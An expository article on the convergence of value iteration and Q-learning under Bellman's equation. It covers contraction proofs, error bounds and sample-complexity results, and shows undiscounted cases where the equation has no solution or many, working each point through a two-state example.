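# Convergence of an AI agent's value estimates under Bellman's equation

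## What does Bellman's equation say, and what is successive approximation?

Bellman's equation is the central equation of dynamic programming, a method for planning a sequence of decisions. It is also central to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent (a program that acts) learns from rewards. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His equation relates the value of each situation, meaning the reward the agent can expect to collect from there on, to the values of the situations that may come next. The unknown values therefore appear on both sides. One way to solve the equation is to start with a guess for the values, use it to compute the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Mathematicians call this successive approximation,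 and in the standard case it converges to the same answer from any starting guess.

### States, rewards and values

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), and rewards r(s,a). P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s,a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A single frame of a video game often does not have this property, because a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving.

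A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, possibly at random. Comparing policies requires a single number for each stream of rewards. A plain sum doesn't work if the stream never ends, because many different policies would have an infinite total. The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and about 0.35 ten steps from now. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

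The value function V_π(s) is the expected discounted total when the agent starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q_π(s,a) is the expected discounted total when the agent starts in s, takes action a regardless of π, and follows π afterwards.

### The equation and its solution

Bellman's equation comes from splitting off the first reward. A discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is the same as r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …), and the bracket is again a discounted total, one that starts a step later in the next state. Because of the Markov condition its expected size is the value of that next state. Averaging over the actions of the policy and over the possible next states gives the equation for a fixed policy:

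V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_π(s′) ]

For the best policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The fixed-policy version is a set of linear equations, one per state, and a computer can solve a moderate number of them directly. The second version is nonlinear because of the maximum, which is one reason to solve it by repetition. The corresponding equation for Q has the maximum inside the sum, over actions at the next state: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′).

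A problem with two states is enough to see the equation at work.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A |
| A | go | 0 | B |
| B | (no choice) | 2 | B |

Let γ be 0.9. Nothing leads out of state B, so its equation involves only its own value: V(B) = 2 + 0.9·V(B), which gives V(B) = 20. For A the equation is V(A) = max{1 + 0.9·V(A), 0 + 0.9·20}, where the first entry is the value of staying and the second is the value of going to B, which is 18. Going is the better action, so V(A) = 18. If staying were better, V(A) would equal 1 + 0.9·V(A), which gives V(A) = 10, less than the 18 from going. Substituting V(A) = 18 confirms the solution, since staying is then worth 1 + 0.9·18 = 17.2, which is less than 18.

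The two Q-values in A, 17.2 for "stay" and 18 for "go", are close even though an agent that always stays collects only 10, because Q(A, stay) is the value of staying for one step and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that tosses a coin in A at every step does nearly as well as the best one, with a value of about 17.3.

Much of the theory treats the right-hand side of the equation as an object in its own right. Let U be any guess at the values, one number per state. The Bellman operator T turns U into a new function TU:

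(TU)(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) U(s′) ]

Bellman's equation can then be written as V = TV. A solution is a function that T leaves unchanged, called a fixed point of T. For example, if the values are 18 for A and 20 for B, T returns the same pair. If they are 10 and 20, T returns 18 and 20, so (10, 20) is not a fixed point of T. It is, however, the fixed point of the operator for the policy "always stay", which takes no maximum. Every policy has such an operator, with its own fixed point.

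Successive approximation, also called value iteration in this setting, is the rule Uₙ₊₁ = TUₙ. If the first guess U₀ is zero everywhere, Uₙ is the best discounted total the agent could collect in n steps. In the example, the first round gives 1 for A and 2 for B, far from the true values of 18 and 20.

The Bellman error of a guess is the difference between the guess and what T returns for it, while the value error is the difference between the guess and the true value. The two can differ a great deal. For the all-zero guess, the Bellman errors are 1 and 2, while the value errors are 18 and 20. Anyone with a model of the problem can compute the Bellman error, but computing the value error requires knowing the true value. A guess can also be judged by its greedy policy, which takes the action in each state that looks best under the current estimates. Under the all-zero guess, that action is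 "stay", which is wrong.

### Bellman's functional equations and Shapley's games

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954), an address given to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953, starts from the classical way of planning rather than from discounted rewards. The classical method is to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return from each, and choose the sequence with the largest return. The list becomes unmanageable with more than a few stages, and Bellman thought the method "virtually impossible" when chance affects the outcomes. His solution was to look for a rule that gives the next decision in terms of the current state, since nobody needs the whole sequence. He based the rule on what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first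 decision produced.

One of his examples has two gold mines and one delicate machine. In the first mine the machine digs out a fraction r of the remaining gold with probability p, and otherwise breaks for good. In the second mine the fraction is s and the probability q. Let f(x,y) be the most gold one can expect when the mines hold x and y. Then

f(x,y) = max{ p[rx + f((1−r)x, y)], q[sy + f(x, (1−s)y)] }

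No discount factor appears, yet p and q shrink the future return just as γ does, because a broken machine earns nothing more.

This is a functional equation, one whose unknown is a whole function. Bellman (1953), in *Some Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, explained the attraction of such equations with an investment problem. An investor splits x dollars into two parts, y and x − y, earns g(y) on one and h(x−y) on the other, and has a reduced sum ay + b(x−y) left to invest at the next stage, where a and b are below 1. If the process runs for N stages, it takes N different functions to describe it. If it runs for ever, one function is enough, since after any number of stages an endless process still lies ahead:

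f(x) = max over y of [ g(y) + h(x−y) + f(ay + b(x−y)) ]

Once the equation replaces the original problem, someone must prove that it has exactly one solution. Bellman noted that uniqueness has economic as well as mathematical importance here. If there were a second solution, the planner would have two answers and no way to choose between them. In this problem a second solution is easy to find, because adding the same constant to f on both sides keeps the equation true. Bellman excluded such cases by admitting only bounded functions that are continuous at zero and equal to zero there, and then proved existence and uniqueness by successive approximations.

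Bellman needed the method to compute solutions as well as to prove results. In *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1953) complained of the "resolute and impartial insolubility" of his equations and proposed to iterate from "a guess at the solution". The natural first guess was the best return from a single stage, but he did not expect convergence from there to be very rapid at first. He therefore suggested guessing a policy instead, computing what it earns, and applying the operator T to that. The result is never worse than the initial policy. In the two-state example, the policy "always stay" earns 10 in A and 20 in B, and one application of T turns these values into the exact solution. Bellman also preferred this approach in his address, because he considered the policies more important than the function f.

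The notation of states and transition probabilities arrived with Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, a short paper prompted by the problem of when to inspect and replace industrial machinery. In state i a decision q brings a return bᵢ(q) and leads to state j with probability aᵢⱼ(q), so the best total over N stages is

f_N(i) = max_q [ bᵢ(q) + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(q) f_N−1(j) ]

This is value iteration without γ, so the totals can keep growing. Bellman proved that if every transition probability is at least some positive minimum, no return is negative and at least one is positive, the totals grow in proportion to N, at the same rate from every state. The values therefore never converge, but the gain per stage does.

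Lloyd Shapley had already published an iteration that converges. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two players who move through a set of states. In each state, both choose a move at the same time, and one pays the other an amount that depends on the two moves. The game then either stops or moves to another state, and the probability of stopping is never zero. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's equation has the same form as Bellman's. It sets the value of a state equal to the value of a single-round game whose payoffs are the immediate payment plus the expected value of what follows.

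Shapley's proof treats the right-hand side of the equation as a map T and applies it repeatedly to an arbitrary starting vector. If the chance of stopping is always at least s, each application shrinks the gap between any two vectors to at most 1 − s times its former size. The iteration therefore converges to the only fixed point of T. Kalogiannis (2021) works through the proof in modern notation in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*.

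A stochastic game with only one player is a Markov decision process, as Abraham Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. A constant probability 1 − γ of stopping after each step then has the same effect as a discount factor of γ. In the two-state example, γ = 0.9 corresponds to a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each step. A stay in B therefore lasts ten steps on average, and at 2 per step the expected total is again 20.

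Shapley's result is the firmer of the two starting points because he named a condition and proved it sufficient for convergence and a unique solution. Bellman wrote only that the physical background "will usually provide precisely the conditions" for his iteration to converge quickly and have a unique solution, which left readers to check this in each application.

### Computing values and learning them

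Bellman's and Shapley's calculations require writing T down, which means knowing every reward and every transition probability. Bellman and Kalaba (1960), in *Dynamic programming and adaptive processes*, pointed out that a controller may know everything, something or nothing about the underlying process, and that it might have to learn from experience as the process unfolds. Reinforcement learning deals with that case. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, dynamic programming uses a known model and updates all states in each sweep, whereas reinforcement learning uses observed transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and updates only the entry for the state and action that have just occurred.

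The simplest such update is temporal-difference learning. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent changes its estimate by a fraction α of the discrepancy it has observed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Suppose an agent in B starts with estimates of zero and uses α = 0.1. It receives 2 and raises its estimate of V(B) from 0 to 0.2, whereas applying T would raise it to 2. Small steps are useful when rewards are random. If B gave a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, T would still use the average of 2, but the agent would see only 0 or 4 on each visit, and small steps would let it average these rewards over many visits. Q-learning applies the same idea to the Q-function of the best policy, moving Q(s,a) towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′).

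An agent learning from experience may also never see the results of some actions, whereas a model covers them all. Suppose an agent in A starts with all its Q-values at zero, happens to stay first, and from then on always takes the action with the higher estimate. It will never try "go", and its estimate for staying will climb to 10. That is the correct value for the policy of always staying, but not the optimal value. Convergence results for Q-learning therefore assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This problem is also why the literature separates on-policy learning, in which the agent learns about a policy from that policy's own data, from off-policy learning, in which the data come from another source. Even with enough exploration, learning from samples may be slower than dynamic programming. According to Rawat, dynamic programming approaches the solution at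 a geometric rate, with the error falling by a constant factor per sweep, while the guaranteed rates for learning from samples are slower.

The two-state problem meets every assumption behind the convergence guarantee for successive approximation. Its discount factor is below 1, its rewards are bounded, a table holds a separate number for each state, T is available exactly, and neither the rewards nor the transitions change between rounds. The designer of a learning agent can choose the discount factor and cap the rewards, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Chess has far more positions than any table could hold, so a neural network has to estimate the values of many positions with shared parameters. The agent also learns from samples instead of the exact T. As it improves, it visits different states and so changes its own data, and the people or programs it deals with may respond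 in ways that alter the rewards and transitions. Rawat finds no global convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning outside the tabular setting. The remaining questions are which of these assumptions convergence to a single solution depends on, and which of them an agent learning in a changing world can meet.

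## Why does discounting guarantee convergence to a single solution?

The Bellman operator T multiplies the value guessed for the next state by γ, which is less than 1. Applying T to two different guesses therefore shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. After enough rounds, any two starting guesses lead to almost the same values, and both approach the solution. The proof needs only a few facts about averages and maxima.

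### T is a contraction

Let U and W be two guesses at the values, and let d be their largest difference in any state, which is their distance in the maximum norm. Pick a state s and an action a. Under U the action is worth r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) U(s′), and under W it is worth the same expression with W in place of U. The reward appears in both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

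γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ U(s′) − W(s′) ]

The sum is a probability-weighted average of differences. None of the differences is larger than d in absolute value, so their average isn't either, and the whole expression lies between −γd and γd. For a fixed policy's operator, this nearly finishes the proof, because averaging over the policy's actions can't enlarge the difference.

For the best policy, T also takes a maximum over actions, and the best action under U may not be the best one under W. Suppose a is best under U and is worth x there. Under W the same action is worth at least x − γd, and the best action under W is worth at least as much as a. The maximum under W is therefore at most γd below the maximum under U. Exchanging U and W gives the same limit in the other direction, so

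‖TU − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖U − W‖

where the double bars stand for the maximum norm. T is a contraction with factor γ.

Taking the maximum can even remove the difference between two guesses. In the two-state problem, with γ = 0.9, the guesses (10, 20) and (18, 20) for the states (A, B) are 8 apart. Staying in A is worth 10 under the first guess and 17.2 under the second, but going to B is worth 18 under both. T therefore returns (18, 20) for both guesses.

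The result depends on how one measures distance. The guesses (18, 20) and (18, 21) differ only in B, by 1. T turns them into (18, 20) and (18.9, 20.9), which differ by 0.9 in both states. The distance in the maximum norm falls from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) rises from 1 to about 1.27.

### Banach's theorem

In 1922 Stefan Banach published a proof that a contraction mapping a complete space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and that repeatedly applying the contraction leads to that point from any start. A space is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Bounded value functions form a complete space under the maximum norm.

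Let c be the size of the first change, from U₀ to U₁ = TU₀. Each later change is at most γ times the one before, so all the changes add up to at most c/(1 − γ). Because this total is finite, the guesses converge to a limit V. Since TUₙ = Uₙ₊₁, TUₙ also approaches V. But TUₙ approaches TV as well, because the distance between TUₙ and TV is at most γ times the distance between Uₙ and V. Hence TV = V, so V is a solution.

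If there were another solution W, T would leave both V and W unchanged, and so would leave the distance between them unchanged. T must also shrink that distance to at most γ times its size, which is possible only if the distance is zero. Finally, each application of T brings a guess closer to V by at least the factor γ:

‖Uₙ − V‖ ≤ γⁿ ‖U₀ − V‖

To guarantee a fixed point, a map must multiply the distance between any two points by at most some fixed number less than 1, and γ is such a number. The map x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards brings points closer together without meeting this condition, and it has no fixed point because it always adds something.

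Starting from zero, the two-state problem gives these values:

| Iteration | Worth of "stay" in A | Worth of "go" in A | Value of A | Value of B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 6.88 | 13.12 |

The preferred action in A changes from "stay" to "go" at the third iteration. With two steps to play, moving to B gives up a reward of 1 now and leaves only one step to collect the reward of 2. With three steps, moving gives the higher return. "Go" remains the preferred action after that, so the agent has the optimal policy while its values are still far too low. The largest error falls by exactly a tenth per iteration, so the actual convergence rate in this problem equals the guaranteed rate, γ.

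### Blackwell's conditions and Denardo's abstraction

The statistician David Blackwell gave a convenient test for contraction in his 1965 paper *Discounted Dynamic Programming*. An operator on bounded functions is a contraction if it meets two conditions:

- Monotonicity: if U is no larger than W in every state, then TU is no larger than TW in every state.
- Discounting: there is a number β below 1 such that adding a constant c ≥ 0 to all the values of U raises TU by at most βc.

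Suppose U and W differ by at most d, so U ≤ W + d everywhere. Monotonicity gives TU ≤ T(W + d), and discounting gives T(W + d) ≤ TW + βd. So TU exceeds TW by at most βd, and by symmetry TW exceeds TU by at most βd.

The Bellman operator satisfies both the monotonicity and discounting conditions, with β = γ. Higher values at the next state can't make any action worse, and adding a constant c to every state's value adds γc to the value of every action. Bellman's gold-mining equation also satisfies both conditions if its two survival probabilities are below 1, with the larger one as β. His investment equation fails the discounting condition because it still holds when a constant is added to f. Shapley's operator for two-player games satisfies both conditions, with β equal to one minus the smallest chance of stopping.

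Eric Denardo's *Contraction Mappings in the Theory Underlying Dynamic Programming* (1967) also covers returns that are not a reward plus a discounted average. It uses an abstract function h(s,a,V) for the return from taking action a in state s when V gives the values of the states that follow. If h is a contraction in V, the equation V(s) = max_a h(s,a,V) has a unique solution. Denardo used monotonicity to show that this solution is also the best return that any policy can achieve.

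For some ways of defining returns, the solution to Bellman's equation differs from the best value a policy can achieve. Suppose the return in one state is minus half the value of a second state, where the agent can choose a return of 0 or 1. In the equation's solution, the second state has value 1, so the first has value −0.5. But a policy that chooses 0 in the second state gets 0 in the first, which is better. This can't happen with ordinary rewards. For any policy π, the operator T_π returns at most what T returns, so the solution V satisfies T_πV ≤ TV = V. Because T_π is monotone, applying it repeatedly preserves the inequality, and the left side converges to V_π. Therefore no policy earns more than V in any state, and the greedy policy for V earns exactly V.

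Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook *Abstract DP* still builds the theory on monotonicity and contraction, with a weighted form of the maximum norm.

### When to stop, and how good the policy is

A programmer running value iteration can't see the remaining value error, but can see how much the values changed in the last round. Call the largest change c. The next change is at most γc, the one after that γ²c, and so on, which gives

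‖Uₙ − V‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ‖Uₙ − Uₙ₋₁‖

In the table, the last change at iteration 3 is 5.42 − 3.8 = 1.62. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 9, so the bound is 14.58, which equals the true error. Stopping as soon as the values change by less than 0.01 could therefore leave an error of up to 0.09. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 requires the change to fall to about 0.0011, which takes 73 iterations here. By the same reasoning, the value error of any guess is at most 1/(1 − γ) times its Bellman error.

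*On error bounds for successive approximation methods* (1976) generalised and strengthened earlier bounds of this kind by James MacQueen and Denardo. One improvement uses the span of the change in values, which is its largest entry minus its smallest. If every value rises by the same amount, the ranking of the actions doesn't change. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) gives a rule of this type: once the span of the last change is at most ε(1 − γ)/γ, the policy earns within ε of the optimum. At iteration 4 in the example, both values rise by 1.458, so the span is zero and the programmer can stop with an optimal policy, 69 iterations earlier than the rule for accurate values allows.

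For an agent that has to act, the policy matters more than the values. Rawat credits Satinder Singh and Richard Yee with a 1994 bound on what an agent loses by acting greedily on inexact values. If the estimates are within ε of the true values everywhere, the greedy policy's value in any state is at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below the best policy's. The proof splits the loss L into the loss from a wrong action now and the loss from wrong actions later. The first is at most 2γε, because the estimates can understate the better action by at most γε and overstate the worse one by at most γε. The second is at most γL. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

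*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) states the same bound and adds that the greedy policy is exactly optimal when the error is below some positive threshold. In the two-state problem, the threshold is 4/9. The guess (18.45, 19.55) is wrong by 0.45 in each state, just above the threshold. Under this guess, staying is valued at 17.605 and going at 17.595, so the greedy policy stays forever and earns 10 instead of 18. The loss is 8 and the bound is 8.1, so the bound is nearly tight here. It can also be very loose. At iteration 2, the values are wrong by 16.2 and the bound is 291.6, but the greedy policy loses nothing.

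All of these quantities get worse as γ approaches 1, when the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Iterations to cut the error a hundredfold | Stopping factor γ/(1 − γ) | Policy-loss factor 2γ/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 99 | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 999 | 1,998 |

Researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. For γ = 0.99, Rawat takes the last column to mean that a 1% error in the values can cause up to a 198% error in the value of the policy. If rewards are never negative, an agent can't lose more than 100% of the optimal value, so a 198% bound doesn't rule anything out.

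The iteration counts are worst cases. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) proves that if only one policy is optimal, the span of the error shrinks faster than by a factor of γ per step. The example is an extreme case because both values have the same error from iteration 3 onwards, so the span is zero.

### Q-learning as a noisy version

Q-learning uses observed transitions in place of the exact T. With a step size α, each new table entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a target:

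Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

The target in the brackets depends on which next state occurred. Its average over the possible next states is (TQ)(s,a), where T is now the Bellman operator for Q. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls the target an unbiased estimate of the Bellman operator. This is an advantage of learning Q rather than V. The equation for Q takes the maximum inside the average over next states, so one observed next state can be used in place of the average. The equation for V takes the maximum outside the average, and the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average.

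Each update is thus a partial step of successive approximation plus noise. Csáji and Monostori set out conditions under which iterations of this type converge. The operator must be a contraction in the maximum norm. The noise must have zero mean and bounded variance, given everything that has happened so far. For each entry of the table, the step sizes must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify. Constant steps don't, because the effect of the noise never fades. Steps of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on don't either, because their sum is finite and may be too small for the estimate to reach the solution.

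The step sizes for each entry must have an infinite sum, so the agent must never stop exploring. A single run of the two-state problem doesn't meet this condition, because the agent never returns to A after going to B. Someone has to keep putting it back in A. The problem must also stay fixed, or the fixed point moves.

These conditions suffice because they allow the bound on the error to be lowered repeatedly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the table starts at zero, every entry stays between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), because each new entry is an average of numbers in that range. The largest error therefore has a finite size D. By the contraction property, every target is within γD of the correct value, apart from noise. As updates accumulate, the old entries lose their weight and the noise averages out, so all errors eventually stay below a level slightly above γD, such as (1 + γ)D/2. The same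 argument applies to this smaller bound, and repeating it shows that the error converges to zero with probability 1.

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, gave a proof that relies on only one outside result. Proofs in this field are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, cites a peer-reviewed paper that needed an erratum because a major result was false, and responded by proving the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean proof assumes that the agent gathers its data with one fixed policy, under which it can get from every state-action pair to every other and doesn't move in a rigid cycle. It also assumes that the step size at time t is 1/(t + 2) raised to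 a power between 2/3 and 1. Zhang attributes the lower limit of 2/3 to the method of proof. The 1992 theorem allows the agent to change its policy as it learns, provided that it never stops trying every action in every state.

### How long Q-learning takes

Convergence in the limit can still be too slow to be practical. For state B alone, which has no noise, a step size of 1/t at update t multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/t. This step size meets the conditions for convergence, but cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ updates, compared with 44 for exact value iteration. With the step size 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), which shrinks more slowly at first, it takes 990 updates. Li and colleagues list known bounds that show a similar contrast. The bound for 1/t contains the factor 2 to the power 1/(1 − γ), which is 1,024 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99.

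With a constant step size α, larger steps bring the estimate near the solution sooner but leave it fluctuating more widely around it. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, quantify this trade-off for independent samples. The average update is a contraction with factor 1 − p(1 − γ), where p is the probability of sampling the rarest state-action pair. In the two-state problem, with its three pairs sampled equally often, the factor is about 0.967 instead of 0.9. Their bound on the mean squared error has two parts, one from the initial guess, which shrinks geometrically, and one from noise, which stays proportional to α.

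The most recent bound applies to an agent that learns from one continuous run. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a fixed behaviour policy and a table that starts at zero. With a suitable constant step size, all entries are within ε of the correct values with high probability after a number of steps of order

H⁴/(μ ε²) + h

up to logarithmic factors, for ε up to 1. H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and μ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its rarest state-action pair. The term h is the longest expected time to get from one pair to another when the run is played backwards, and it measures how long exploration takes. An earlier bound had an exploration term that grew with H, and Peng removed that dependence. Since the step size in the theorem depends on quantities the agent doesn't know, Peng also gives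 a rule that sets it by counting visits during the first half of the run.

Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the main term by 10,000, whereas exact value iteration needs only about ten times as many rounds. Only part of this increase is unavoidable when learning from samples. Li and colleagues constructed a problem with four states and two actions in which the number of iterations Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of H. For the best possible methods, the number grows only with the third power. Temporal-difference learning for a fixed policy achieves that too, because it takes no maximum. In Q-learning, the maximum over noisy estimates tends to select the ones that are too high, so an operation that is harmless in the exact T slows convergence when the estimates are noisy.

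Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then solve the estimated problem avoid this drawback. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report that such methods are statistically optimal whether the agent has a simulator, explores for itself or learns from stored data. They consider it an open question whether methods that store no model, like Q-learning, can also be statistically optimal in all cases while still using less memory.

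### The assumptions

Exact successive approximation converges to a single solution, and the greedy policy for that solution is optimal, under these assumptions:

- The next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent can tell which state it is in.
- The discount factor is a constant below 1. At γ = 1 the contraction factor is 1 and the proof fails.
- Rewards are bounded, and only bounded functions count as solutions. With infinitely many states there may be unbounded ones as well.
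- Each state has a finite number of actions, so that one of them is best.
- The table has a separate entry for each state and can hold whatever T returns.
- The computer applies T exactly, to all states in every round.
- Rewards and transition probabilities don't change between rounds.

Tabular Q-learning doesn't need the exact T, but it needs some further assumptions in return:

- There are finitely many state-action pairs, and the agent updates each of them infinitely often.
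- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity and their squares to a finite number.
- The sampled targets are correct on average, given the past, and their noise has bounded variance.
- For Peng's finite-time bound, the agent also follows one fixed behaviour policy that keeps every pair within reach, starts its table at zero and uses a constant step size small enough for the accuracy it wants.

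## When does the exact equation have no solution, or several?

Without discounting, Bellman's equation can have no solution, or infinitely many, even when the agent knows the problem exactly and stores every value in a table. Discounting is often a convenience rather than part of the task. For example, the owner of a delivery robot has no particular reason to value a reward at the hundredth step at about a third of the same reward at the first, as γ = 0.99 does. Lee and Ryu (2023), in *Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring*, note that many deep reinforcement learning systems use no discounting. With γ = 1, the contraction proof shows only that T never moves two guesses further apart. T may leave their distance unchanged, in which case the guesses need not converge to a single answer.

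### Four undiscounted problems

| Problem | Equation at γ = 1 | Solutions | Successive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loop that pays 1 per step | V = 1 + V | None | 0, 1, 2, 3, … |
| A loop that pays 0 per step | V = V | Every number | Keeps the starting guess |
| A and B alternate, reward 0 | V(A) = V(B), V(B) = V(A) | Every pair of equal numbers | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), … |
| Quit for 1 or wait for 0 | V = max(1, V) | Every number from 1 upwards | 0, 1, 1, … or 5, 5, 5, … |

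The loop with reward 1 has an infinite total reward, so no finite number can be its value. The loop with reward 0 has a total of 0, but any number satisfies its equation, which requires only that the value now equal the value one step later. When two states alternate, solutions exist, but the iteration may not approach any of them. For example, T maps the guess (1, 0) to (0, 1), and both are 0.5 away from the solution (0.5, 0.5).

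In "quit or wait", quitting earns 1 and ends the process, so the true value is 1. Suppose the starting guess is 5. Waiting then looks worth 5 and quitting 1, so T returns 5 and the Bellman error is zero. The greedy agent waits, and because its state and estimates don't change, it keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. Even at the correct value, V = 1, both actions look worth 1, so an agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting also earns nothing.

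A discount factor of 0.9 removes both problems. The equation becomes V = max(1, 0.9V), and a guess of 5 falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and reaches 1 in the sixteenth round. Waiting is then worth 0.9, which is less than 1, so there is no tie.

### Processes that are certain to end

The guarantee holds again if the process is certain to end. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent moves, partly at random, towards a terminal state whose value is zero, and rewards along the way are not discounted. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) uses the standard terms, calling a policy proper if it is certain to terminate from every state and improper otherwise. For proper policies, T is again a contraction, in a weighted maximum norm.

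Suppose there are finitely many states and every policy is proper. The weight of state s is w(s), the largest expected number of steps to termination from s under any policy. Let W be the largest weight. Each action uses one step, so whichever action the agent takes in s, the expected weight of the next state is at most w(s) − 1. For any two guesses, let d be the largest value, over all states s, of their difference in s divided by w(s). The guesses differ by at most d·w(s′) in any next state s′, so after one application of T they differ by at most d·(w(s) − 1) in s. Dividing by w(s) again gives at most d(1 − 1/W).

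T therefore multiplies the weighted distance between two estimates by at most 1 − 1/W, so by Banach's theorem the equation has exactly one solution and iteration converges to it from any initial guess. W corresponds to the effective horizon, so a longest expected time of 10 steps gives the same factor as γ = 0.9. Undiscounted text generation with a maximum answer length also belongs to this class.

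In a finite problem with improper policies, Bellman's equation still has only one solution if at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has a total reward of minus infinity from some state. Giving each wait in "quit or wait" a reward of −0.01 meets this condition. The equation becomes V = max(1, V − 0.01), whose only solution is 1. Convergence from a bad guess is slow, however. A guess of 5 falls by 0.01 per round, so it takes 400 rounds to reach 1.

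### Bertsekas's extra and missing solutions

Control theorists usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, so their T takes a minimum. *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is at cost 0 or move to a terminal state at cost 1. Its cost J satisfies J = min(J, 1), which every number from 0 to 1 solves. The optimal cost is 0, because the agent can stay forever. Apart from signs, the equation is the same as in "quit or wait", but waiting forever is the best policy here and the worst one there. The correct solution depends on what the agent collects over an infinite future, which a one-step equation doesn't specify.

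Policy iteration can fail on the same example. It computes the values of a policy, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats. If it starts with the policy of paying 1, the cost of the state is 1. Staying then also appears to cost 1, so the method may stop with the policy of paying 1, even though the payment is unnecessary.

The starting guess can sometimes select the right solution. When no cost is negative, the optimal cost is the smallest non-negative solution, which suggests starting from zero and letting the guesses rise. This works if each state has finitely many actions, but it can fail with infinitely many, as another of Bertsekas's examples shows. An agent at a position x ≥ 0 can stop at a cost of 1, or move right by any positive distance at a cost of x. Moving forever costs an infinite amount, so the agent should stop at once and the optimal cost is 1 everywhere.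 But value iteration from zero computes the best cost over k steps, and an agent at position 0 can take k steps so small that their total cost is arbitrarily close to zero. The k-step cost is min(1, kx), which is 0 at x = 0 for every k. Value iteration from zero therefore doesn't find the optimal cost, even though it is the equation's only solution among non-negative functions that are zero at the terminal state.

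*Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) identifies the smallest and largest solutions for deterministic problems with non-negative costs and a cost-free destination. The smallest is the best cost over all policies, and the largest is the best cost over policies that reach the destination in a finite number of steps. In "stay free or pay 1", these are 0 and 1.

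A natural way to make the solution unique is to add a small cost δ for each step the agent takes before reaching the destination. Staying forever then has infinite cost, and the best remaining choice is to leave, at a cost of 1 + δ. As δ goes to zero, this cost tends to 1, but the optimal cost in the original problem is 0. The added cost therefore changes the problem from finding the lowest-cost behaviour to finding the lowest-cost way to reach the destination.

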